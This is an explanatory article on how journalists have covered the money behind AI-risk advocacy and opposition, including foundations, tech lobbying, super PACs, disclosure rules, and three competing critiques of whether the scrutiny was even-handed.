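# Journalism about the money behind AI risk concern and AI risk dismissal

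## The groups, the money and the reporting

Since 2023, reporters in Washington, London, Brussels and California have investigated who pays for the argument over artificial intelligence. Some followed grants from foundations that fear advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Others followed the lobbyists and campaign donations of technology companies and investors who wanted fewer rules. A funding exposé is an article whose main finding is who pays the people trying to influence policy. The money falls roughly into two categories. Money behind concern goes to people and groups who argue that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and needs rules. Money behind dismissal goes to fighting such rules, often by claiming that the risks are speculative, though some of the funders don't deny the risks.

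The dispute took its present form quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and by that autumn the US Congress, the White House and the British government were working on responses. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. By the congressional elections of November 2026, both pools of money were funding campaign advertising.

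### Who pays, and whom

The largest funder on the side of concern is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco. According to its *Governance* page, most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, who also cover its running costs. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving to reflect its growing work for other donors, according to its press release (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI is only part of what it does. The couple's largest grants include at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium and $200 million to Evidence Action, both of which work on health in poor countries, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, a profile in Fortune (Coacci, 2025).

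Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to preventing AI catastrophe. Its best-known donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. He had also funded work on AI risk, and FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) recounted. The scandal was still recent when reporters began to look at AI safety grants in 2023.

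Three recipients recur in the reporting. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows, who work for a year or two in a government office or think tank while an outside body pays their salary. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the May 2023 extinction statement some months after receiving a $5.2 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute organised a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. It depends much less on Open Philanthropy. Coacci puts the couple's support at $1 million, while most of the institute's endowment came from cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave in 2021.

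The most outspoken funder on the other side is Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that many people who voice worries about AI are paid to do so. During these years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, the files that let anyone run and alter them, so duties on developers of open models would have applied to it directly. IBM, which sells AI to businesses, wants governments to regulate particular uses of the technology rather than the models themselves. Nvidia sells the chips and has fought limits on exporting them. Trade associations such as TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce lobby for many companies at once.

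### What each kind of money leaves on record

Reporters can trace this money only if someone has to record it or chooses to. The rules below are US federal rules; California, the UK and the EU have their own.

Grants from private foundations have the fullest public record. A foundation's yearly tax return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is public and lists every recipient and amount, along with the foundation's own large donors, although it can appear most of a year after the year it covers. Open Philanthropy went further than the law requires and posted many grants on its website with its reasons for making them. But it is made up of several legal entities. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, a "social welfare organization" and the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, and shows most of the staff working for two other entities that make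 no grants. A public charity must publish its grants but may keep its donors' names private. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts, and the charity reports those gifts without linking them to the donor.

Fellowships are harder to trace. Congress keeps a searchable public database of lobbyists but not of fellows and who pays them, so reporters depend on the payer's website, the fellow's own biography and interviews. For the executive branch, they can also request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which does not cover Congress. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) is based on records from such a request. It appeared in the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet owned by the billionaire Philip Anschutz. The records revealed payment terms that outsiders would not otherwise have known.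 Georgetown University kept paying the salary of Benjamin Buchanan, an AI specialist from one of its think tanks, while he worked in the Biden White House, and the government reimbursed the university each month. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits, allowed the arrangement.

Congress runs a database of registered lobbying that anyone can search. Lobbyists file every quarter, naming the client, the bills and agencies concerned and an estimate of the total spent. They need not state which side of a bill the client was on, whom they met, or how the total divides between subjects. Meta's filings therefore give a total for all its federal lobbying, including on AI, children's safety and taxes, but no separate figure for AI. Lobbying funded by trade association dues is even harder to trace, because the association reports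 it under its own name and need not show how much of it each company paid for.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), naming each donor who gives more than $200 in a year and disclosing each large advertising purchase within a day or two. These reports make the money of 2026 much easier to follow than the money of 2023. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, writes in *The AI factions* (2026) that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs opposed to most state AI laws. She took the figures from the filings, through a tracker run by Transformer, a newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

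The last type of group is the social welfare organization, a nonprofit under section 501(c)(4) of the US tax code that does not have to name its donors. It may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as politics is not its main purpose. It files a return with the IRS, but since 2020 that return has not had to include donors' names. If it gives money to a super PAC, the FEC filing names the nonprofit, and the original donor stays unnamed unless they come forward. Both sides use these organizations. Coefficient Giving has its Action Fund, and Anthropic gave $40 million, according to Gage, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

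Money for AI safety was therefore easier to report on than company lobbying against AI bills, regardless of the choices reporters made. In 2023, a reporter could find the recipient, amount and purpose of an AI safety grant on a web page, but the records of a company's campaign against an AI bill gave only a quarterly total and a bill number.

### Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and Anthropic

Much of the suspicion about the money behind concern about AI risk rests on one set of relationships, the earliest of which Open Philanthropy disclosed itself. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. It also disclosed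 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky left the OpenAI board in 2021. That year the Amodeis and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario became chief executive, and Daniela, who was by then married to Karnofsky, became president. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round.

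*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) brought these links to a wide audience. The investigation ran in Politico, whose owner, Axel Springer, signed a content deal with OpenAI two months later. It focused on the Horizon fellows but also reported several ties that the 2017 page does not mention. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank with large Open Philanthropy grants, had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In 2016, Sam Altman of OpenAI had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

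Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that the OpenAI grant bought no equity, that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Nobody in the story contradicted the first two points, which are matters of fact. The third is a prediction, and several of Bordelon's experts expected the reverse, because a rich company can afford a licence that a start-up cannot. None of these points applied to Moskovitz's own shares, which were an ordinary investment. He promised that any return would go back "into our philanthropic work."

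In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, by then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), an Associated Press report. The New York Times put the value of Moskovitz's early bet in the billions and described him as worried by the company's speed, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The Times also described him as a former board observer, a role that involves attending meetings without a vote. The transfer seems to mean that Moskovitz will not keep the gain himself, but he still has a tie to the company, because a rise in Anthropic's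 share price now enlarges a pool of charitable money.

Money may soon flow mainly in the other direction. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the offering price in Pollard's report. Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for such gifts, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." The interview was for Semafor, a news company that once had Bankman-Fried as an investor. Karnofsky works at Anthropic.

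### Why two sides is only a rough division

OpenAI and Anthropic fit neither pool. Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate to license powerful AI, but weeks later Time reported that OpenAI had pressed EU officials for lighter rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners." By 2026 money from the two companies was on opposite sides of the same elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, alongside a16z's founders, while Anthropic funded the opposing network.

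Not everyone worried about catastrophe trusts Coefficient Giving, the foundation that pays for most of the work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused the foundation of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests." The accusation appears in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which discloses that Coefficient funds the newsletter.

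A third camp, made up of civil rights groups and AI ethics researchers, thinks that talk of extinction draws attention from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy. In September 2023 several of these groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, held a briefing for Congress on civil rights and AI. Researchers from this camp supplied much of the criticism in Bordelon's story. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told him that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies." She was worried about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they should restrain. Two years later David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) in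 Fortune. Raji wanted Congress to act on present harms, whereas Sacks wanted less regulation. The third camp is also backed by foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, but according to Gage it put no money into the 2026 elections.

Gage counts six factions, and *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the public broadcaster NPR, also rejects the picture of two opposing sides. The two pools are still useful for tracing money, because most of the large sums were spent either for or against rules on advanced AI, but they are a poor guide to what any one person believes.

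### The main stories

- June 2023: Time reports OpenAI's lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act.
- July 2023: The Washington Post describes how donors built up AI-risk groups at Stanford and other universities.
- September 2023: Politico examines effective altruists' influence on the British government's AI plans.
- October 2023: Bordelon reports on the Horizon fellows.
- December 2023: Bordelon reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies help pay for AI fellows in Congress.
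- December 2023: Bordelon describes RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI.
- March 2024: Bordelon writes about the Future of Life Institute and its cryptocurrency fortune.
- May 2024: Bordelon finds industry lobbyists gaining the upper hand in Washington.
- August 2025: The Wall Street Journal reveals the launch of Leading the Future, with more than $100 million.
- April 2026: The Washington Examiner publishes the records on Buchanan's White House post.
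- November 2026: Politico, TechCrunch and others report how the AI super PACs' candidates fared.
- November 2026: The New York Times profiles Moskovitz as Anthropic goes public.

Bordelon wrote five of these twelve stories, and his targets include both foundations and companies. A list of headlines can't show whether reporters examined the two kinds of money equally, because it leaves out how hard they pressed, what they counted as a conflict of interest, and whether anyone followed up each story.

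## Three views on whether the scrutiny was equal

People who have followed this reporting disagree about whom it favoured, and nearly all of them have a stake in the question. Supporters of effective altruism complained that reporters treated foundations as sinister and corporate lobbyists as normal. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, and David Sacks argued the reverse, that a few rich donors had paid for the alarm about AI and the press had hardly noticed. Deborah Raji and other researchers who study AI's present harms are unhappy with both sources of funding. They see a quarrel among technology billionaires that leaves out the people AI already hurts.

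### The complaint from effective altruists

The charge that reporters were harder on the foundations comes mostly from the Effective Altruism Forum, a public discussion site. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the site and has received much of its own money from Open Philanthropy. Readers there took apart Bordelon's October 2023 story on the Horizon fellows, and they returned to him in May 2024, when he wrote about the companies lobbying against AI rules. Put together, their comments make this argument:

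1. Foundations and companies both pay people to influence AI policy, so a reporter should judge both by one standard.
2. Bordelon presented industry lobbying "as business as usual" and philanthropy "as weird and possibly nefarious."
3. He held critics of effective altruism to "a much lower standard" than its defenders.
4. Ties between funders, companies and officials are common in Washington. To investigate them in one case only is an "isolated demand for rigor," meaning a strict test that people apply only to what they already dislike.
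5. Readers therefore came away thinking worse of the foundations than the facts justified.

The charge that critics were held to a lower standard rests mainly on two passages in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In one, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, mocked the fear of catastrophe as "Terminator, blah blah blah." He then asked what basis the claims had, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be. A forum reader answered that the movement had written at enormous length on all three questions and that a few minutes of searching would have found the answers. The complaint has some force, because Bordelon printed the questions without quoting any researcher on why advanced AI might be dangerous.

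In the other passage, Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, predicted that such rules would burden rich companies most. Bordelon then wrote that many experts disagreed, and a reader objected that he gave no reasons. But Raji had given the reason earlier in the story, when she said that only some companies could cope with licensing.

Opinion on the forum was mixed. One reader called the point about conflicts of interest "a very reasonable thing to say." The same reader had a hunch, with 70% confidence, that a study of how companies and foundations usually seek influence in Congress would show nothing unusually risky about Horizon, and asked for any evidence to the contrary. Another told fellow members that Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress was a fact and that they should explain their case to outsiders instead of ranting about journalists.

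In early 2024 a third reader, who had compiled a list of Politico's articles on the movement, said they had read Bordelon's work on other lobbies and found it just as critical. This reader expected him to cover another Silicon Valley lobby next. Bordelon had already done so in December 2023, with his story on the fellows whom companies help pay for. In October 2023 he had described a "sprawling web" around Open Philanthropy, and in May 2024 he called the effort led by IBM and Meta an "influence web." The similar wording counts against the claim that he saw corporate lobbying as business as usual.

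Where his tone did differ, the reason may be innocent. Companies have lobbied Congress for generations, but readers are less familiar with a foundation that pays congressional staff through a second nonprofit. "It's all kind of hidden," Venkatasubramanian told him. A reporter can reasonably spend more words on an unfamiliar arrangement.

To prove a double standard, the forum readers would need cases in which a company did much the same as the foundation and reporters didn't scrutinize it. Paired stories in which reporters asked both the same questions, with the same severity, would weaken the readers' claim. So would evidence from other newsrooms, since nearly all of these comments are about one reporter at one outlet.

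### Weiss-Blatt's case that the press missed the donors

Weiss-Blatt wrote a book about the media's turn against big technology companies and publishes a newsletter called AI Panic. She set out her argument in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, which ran on the technology blog that December, and developed it in a later essay, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. Her author's note at Techdirt lists the book and the newsletter but no funder. The argument runs as follows:

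1. Three donors, Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, are "responsible for the proliferation of hundreds of organizations" concerned with extinction from AI.
2. These organisations changed the news and then the law. Two of them launched the open letters of 2023, newspapers filled with warnings of doom, and strict bills followed.
3. Readers cannot weigh a warning unless they know who gives it, which ideas shaped it and "who underwrites their work."
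4. Reporters "rarely mentioned" the donors.
5. The press therefore gave "this powerful group of people an easy pass."

The ideas she means are effective altruism and the rationality movement, an overlapping circle that grew up around the online forum LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wrote in November 2024 that its ideas had "heavily influenced" the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka was boasting about his own site, but if he is right, the donors' circle matters to the story even where they made no grant.

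She asks reporters to place warnings "within the networks that produce them," without requiring them to denounce anyone. She also suggests harder questions for interviews. For example, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says he worries about the next generation of models, so she would have reporters ask why his group lobbied for limits that would have covered existing ones.

Her evidence about the press is thinner than her evidence about the donors. She used public sources for the money, such as the foundations' own websites and a list of donations compiled by a volunteer, Vipul Naik. She does not count how many articles warned of catastrophe or how many of those named a funder. She says she looked for in-depth reporting on the two movements and found little. Yet in December 2023 she herself had pointed readers to recent reporting on the movement's part in Rishi Sunak's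 AI plans and President Biden's executive order. The Washington Post and Politico published at least five substantial investigations of this money between July 2023 and March 2024.

Those investigations don't fully answer her complaint, because it is largely about everyday news. A reader who saw a headline about extinction in June 2023 may never have seen a long Politico article in October. Only a sample of ordinary stories could settle the question. She would be wrong if reporters in that sample named the funders of warnings roughly as often as they named the financial interests of executives who promised great benefits.

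Some of her details are also questionable. The Techdirt article attributes nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk, which seems inconsistent with the far larger cryptocurrency gift of 2021 that she mentions in the Freethink essay. This matters to the argument because most of the institute's money came from none of her three donors.

Her account of why frightening stories spread raises another difficulty. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote in February 2023 about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's chatbot, and a Microsoft executive said the piece became one of the paper's most-read stories ever. A Guardian writer reported that an article on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker told her that people pay more attention to threats. This suggests that editors had good commercial reasons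 to print alarming stories regardless of who was paying the researchers, which leaves less of the coverage for the donors' money to explain.

She does not ask for the same treatment of the other side, either. She writes that "the AI optimists build" while the people she calls doomsayers try to stop them, and that "they are not the same." But she says reporters should ask about motives whenever anyone makes sweeping predictions under uncertainty. That rule would also apply to Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI and wrote an essay making the sweeping prediction that it will save the world.

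By April 2026, Weiss-Blatt had moved from writing about the funders to addressing the merits of the arguments. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) criticised a documentary for presenting Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as if their views deserved equal weight. Whether that is false balance depends on whether the risk is real, which can't be determined from who the donors are.

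### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks used her research to make a much bigger accusation. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money." As evidence he cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Roytburg (2025) reported the accusation for Fortune in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* and sought replies.

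Sacks had interests of his own. His firm, Craft Ventures, did not immediately answer Roytburg's questions. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as having extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency while steering policy to the industry's benefit. The project is a left-leaning watchdog group that is hostile to Sacks.

Weiss-Blatt argued that the organisations warning of extinction are "a top down" movement, with donors at the top. He went further, arguing that the donors had also changed public opinion. The polls do not establish this, because the United States and China differ in many ways besides the presence of Open Philanthropy, and a gap between two countries at one moment does not show that opinion in either country changed, let alone who changed it.

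Open Philanthropy replied that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also brings "some unprecedented risks," a view it said leaders across the political spectrum share. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people who fear AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. He also objected to the focus on donors, because some wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it." He read Weiss-Blatt's map as hundreds of separate university labs, charities and blogs that shared a vocabulary but showed little sign of coordination.

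Adelstein's account of public opinion has held up less well than his logic. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Donors' money may have contributed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that April on campaigners who pay online video-makers to discuss the danger. ControlAI, one such group, drew little more than 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel over 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Money can clearly buy an audience for the warning, but view counts don't show whether the audience changed its mind. By then, people could also hear the same warning from the heads of AI companies.

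Evidence that opinion shifted among people who saw the paid campaigns, but not among similar people who didn't, would support Sacks's charge. The charge would be much weaker if concern rose equally in both groups or followed news about the technology.

### How the Trump administration used the charge

Sacks left his White House post in 2026 but kept direct access to the president and became co-chairman of the president's science council. In *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, Basu (2026) traced the influence of Sacks and his fellow hosts of All-In, a podcast by technology investors. Basu writes for Axios, a news company that has taken money from OpenAI to open local newsrooms. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed White House officials enough that they considered reviewing new models before release. Trump then weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders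 warned that three months was too long in a race with China.

The dispute reached a mass audience in September. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned with a public warning. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The hosts of the All-In podcast spent much of their next episode on the claim that an organised "doomer" campaign was behind the reaction. Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, interrupted an interview at the podcast's conference to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

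Officials then attacked the movement by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, quoted a Defense Department post on X: "Americanism, not effective altruism." Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian." Sacks again spoke of the Doomer Industrial Complex. Within days, Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported for Semafor that the administration was spreading memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy, and Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of fear about AI.

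The administration's stated reason was that the safety movement's outlook would make America fall behind China. Forlini's article gives a second motive, the worry that slower development could bring down a stock market that AI shares had lifted, and says that attacking effective altruism became a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The campaign does not seem to have persuaded the public, since hostility to AI appeared to grow while it ran. Basu found a fear inside the AI companies that people would come to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as opposition to Trump.

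The charge was a weak explanation for the September alarm. Altman and Amodei had both just issued loud warnings, and Anthropic had paid Coxon a salary. Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic connect the foundation to those companies, but nobody has produced evidence that its money prompted any of the three to speak. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

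These stories also make it hard to argue that the movement still escapes attention. By 9 November it was trying to answer accusations of cult-like behaviour and alarmism in an Agence France-Presse article that the South African broadcaster eNCA published, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Reporters did not always ask the accusers about their money. Scribner's explainer mentions the foundation's grant to OpenAI and quotes Sacks on the "Doomer Industrial Complex", but omits Sacks's own investments. The forum readers could fairly cite that as an example of their complaint. But eight days later, Basu reported at the same outlet that an investors' podcast was supplying the White House with ideas and staff, and that Sacks had given his blessing to a midterm election effort worth more than $100 million.

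### The view that both are tech money

Critics on the left share some of Sacks's suspicion of effective altruism, but they also suspect him. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in The New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. In the same season, the liberal news site Talking Points Memo ran *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, a title close to the question Sacks had been asking from the right.

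The most careful version of this view comes from researchers who work on discrimination, privacy and corporate power. Raji and Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, put much of it to Bordelon in 2023. Sarah Myers West helps run the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that depends on foundation grants. In 2023 she and her colleague Amba Kak argued that the central problem with AI is the power it gives to the few companies that own the data and the computers. Their case can be stated in five steps:

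1. Technology fortunes pay for both sides.
2. Some of the people who warn of extinction "have played an integral role in starting these AI companies," as Salon (2024) put it. Others supplied the early money.
3. Fear of a future catastrophe favours rules that suit today's leading companies. Venkatasubramanian summed up the message as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you."
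4. Congress rarely stays interested in technology for long. "We get one shot," he said.
5. A debate about extinction therefore uses up the chance to deal with biased systems, misinformation, copying of artists' work and the loss of privacy.

Raji called the focus on speculative harm "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." Her criticism does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, because well-funded advocates would use up Congress's attention whether or not they were sincere.

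Other critics do allege a strategy. In *"AI safety" is AI hype* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender argues that safety talk dangerously distracts policymakers. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that campaigns on the present effects of automated decisions.

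Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* argues that AI incumbents spread panic so that governments would restrict AI to "safe hands." The reader-funded blog praised Bordelon's October 2023 story but found it disappointing on why libertarian investors would ask for regulation. Its own explanation was that AI had no natural barriers to entry to protect the incumbents. It said that anyone with enough computing power could build a model, that computing was getting cheaper, and that a law firm could train a small system on its own letters. The theory is coherent, but it came from an unnamed "surveillance state insider," and the blog gave no document or example to support it.

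Spending in the following years does not fit the strategy theory well. If fear of extinction served the whole industry, a16z and Meta would not have worked so hard to resist it, and OpenAI's president would not have helped fund Leading the Future. At most, the theory could describe some companies at some moments, such as OpenAI when Altman asked the Senate for AI licensing in 2023.

The criticism that "both are tech money" also partly applies to the people who make it, so it is less damaging than it sounds. One of this camp's backers, the Omidyar Network, gets its money from the founder of eBay.

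The usual reply to the claim about distraction is that people can worry about two things at once. Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesman for RAND, told Bordelon that analysts "can, and should," discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, noted that some of its researchers emphasise present harms. Levine said that Open Philanthropy also funds people who do not share its fears. A later survey experiment supports the reply where the public is concerned, because reading about catastrophe did not make people less worried about present harms.

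But Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where a committee has limited staff and a limited number of hearings. Refuting him would require showing that offices with a fellow from a safety foundation did as much on bias and privacy as comparable offices without one. His case would be stronger if bills on those subjects stalled when the argument over advanced models began.

Journalists did cover this camp. Raji and Venkatasubramanian supply much of the criticism in Bordelon's October story, and he gives their objections more space than he gives to explaining the catastrophic risk. But he used them as critics of a funder. His sources are researchers, ethics specialists, politicians and spokespeople, and none of them describes being harmed by a biased or faulty system. Raji's camp can therefore complain that even a sympathetic exposé keeps attention on the billionaires.

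### Where the views part

The three groups want different things when they ask for fairness. The forum readers want reporters to apply the same tone and burden of proof to foundations as to companies. Weiss-Blatt wants coverage in proportion to influence, and thinks the donors received far less than their influence warranted. For Raji and her colleagues, equally tough articles about Moskovitz and Andreessen would still leave out people harmed by algorithms, such as someone wrongly denied a loan.

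They also disagree about what a payment proves. Sacks concluded from the donors' money that the fear is fake, and Adelstein replied that a risk can be real no matter who pays to publicise it. Weiss-Blatt says she wants funding reported as context. She also writes of the extinction scenarios that "the validity of the claims hardly matters," because what counts is keeping up a shared story. Venkatasubramanian's demand to know the basis and likelihood of the claims does not depend on funding and would also apply to an engineer with no donor.

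Comparing matched stories could settle part of the dispute between the forum readers and Weiss-Blatt. Within about two months, Bordelon investigated fellows whose salaries were funded by a foundation and others whose salaries were partly funded by Google and Microsoft. The forum readers have a valid complaint if he scrutinized one group much more than the other for similar conduct. If he treated both alike, they lose their best example, although Weiss-Blatt could still say that most other reporters scrutinized nobody.

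Each side also has grounds to suspect the newsrooms. Critics of the safety movement point to the Tarbell fellowships, which place reporters in newsrooms with help from donors worried about AI. The movement's supporters can point to publishers that have signed deals with OpenAI, including the owner of Politico. Either kind of payment would matter most if coverage changed afterward.

The last disagreement is over who had more to spend. Raji felt that Open Philanthropy's network outmatched the civil rights groups, while safety advocates say technology companies outmatch their own groups. Sacks popularized Weiss-Blatt's total for the donors, which was half a billion dollars in 2023 and more than $1 billion by 2025. That total covers roughly a decade and includes money for research, so it is not directly comparable to what companies and investors spent on lobbying or on a single election.

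## What equal scrutiny requires and what funding can prove

Fair coverage could mean any of three things, and a newspaper can meet one standard without meeting the others. The simplest standard is an equal number of stories about each kind of funding. The second is that reporters ask every funder the same questions, which is what the forum readers' demand for a single burden of proof amounts to. The third, Weiss-Blatt's, is attention in proportion to influence. A fuller version would also consider how much a funder spends and how well it hides the spending.

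### One case, three standards

Suppose a foundation that fears AI catastrophe gives $5 million to place fellows in congressional offices. In the same year, a group of technology companies spends $50 million on lobbying. The foundation's main donor owns shares in an AI company, and the technology companies expect a pending AI bill to cost them $400 million a year.

A newspaper that runs four stories on the foundation's money and four on the companies' lobbying has met the standard of equal numbers. But the foundation money totals $5 million and the lobbying $50 million, and readers may assume from the equal coverage that the two efforts are about the same size. Counting stories also ignores their length and tone, so four long investigations of the foundation and four short notes on the companies' quarterly filings would count as equal coverage.

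Under the standard of equal questions, the reporter asks both payers who received the money, what they stand to gain and what changed as a result. The companies save $400 million a year if the bill fails, while the reporter would have to find out whether the bill would raise or lower the value of the donor's shares. The answers may be so different that a harsher story about the companies could be fair. But the standard can't be applied if the newspaper investigates the foundation and never the companies, because there is no second story to compare.

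Another standard is to give each side attention in proportion to its influence. On money alone, the $50 million in lobbying deserves ten times as much attention as the $5 million for the fellows. If only $8 million of the lobbying concerned AI, the ratio falls to 8 to 5. Secrecy and effect could reverse it. The fellows would deserve the closer look if the congressional offices never told visitors who paid them and one fellow drafted a clause that became law, while the companies were lobbying against a bill that had no chance of passing. This standard comes nearest to what readers need, but it is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows how many dollars of lobbying equal one drafted clause, and critics can therefore pick whichever weights suit them.

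### How equal space can mislead

The best-known evidence against using equal space as a test of fairness comes from climate reporting. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 news articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 articles on its causes, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations fully explained the warming. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what the UN's climate panel had concluded.

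Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced coverage took over in 1990, as a small group of scientists and spokespeople began to dispute the findings in the news. Opponents of climate action understood that this balance helped them. In 1998 the press obtained a plan by a group of oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations to spend $600,000 on media relations and measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

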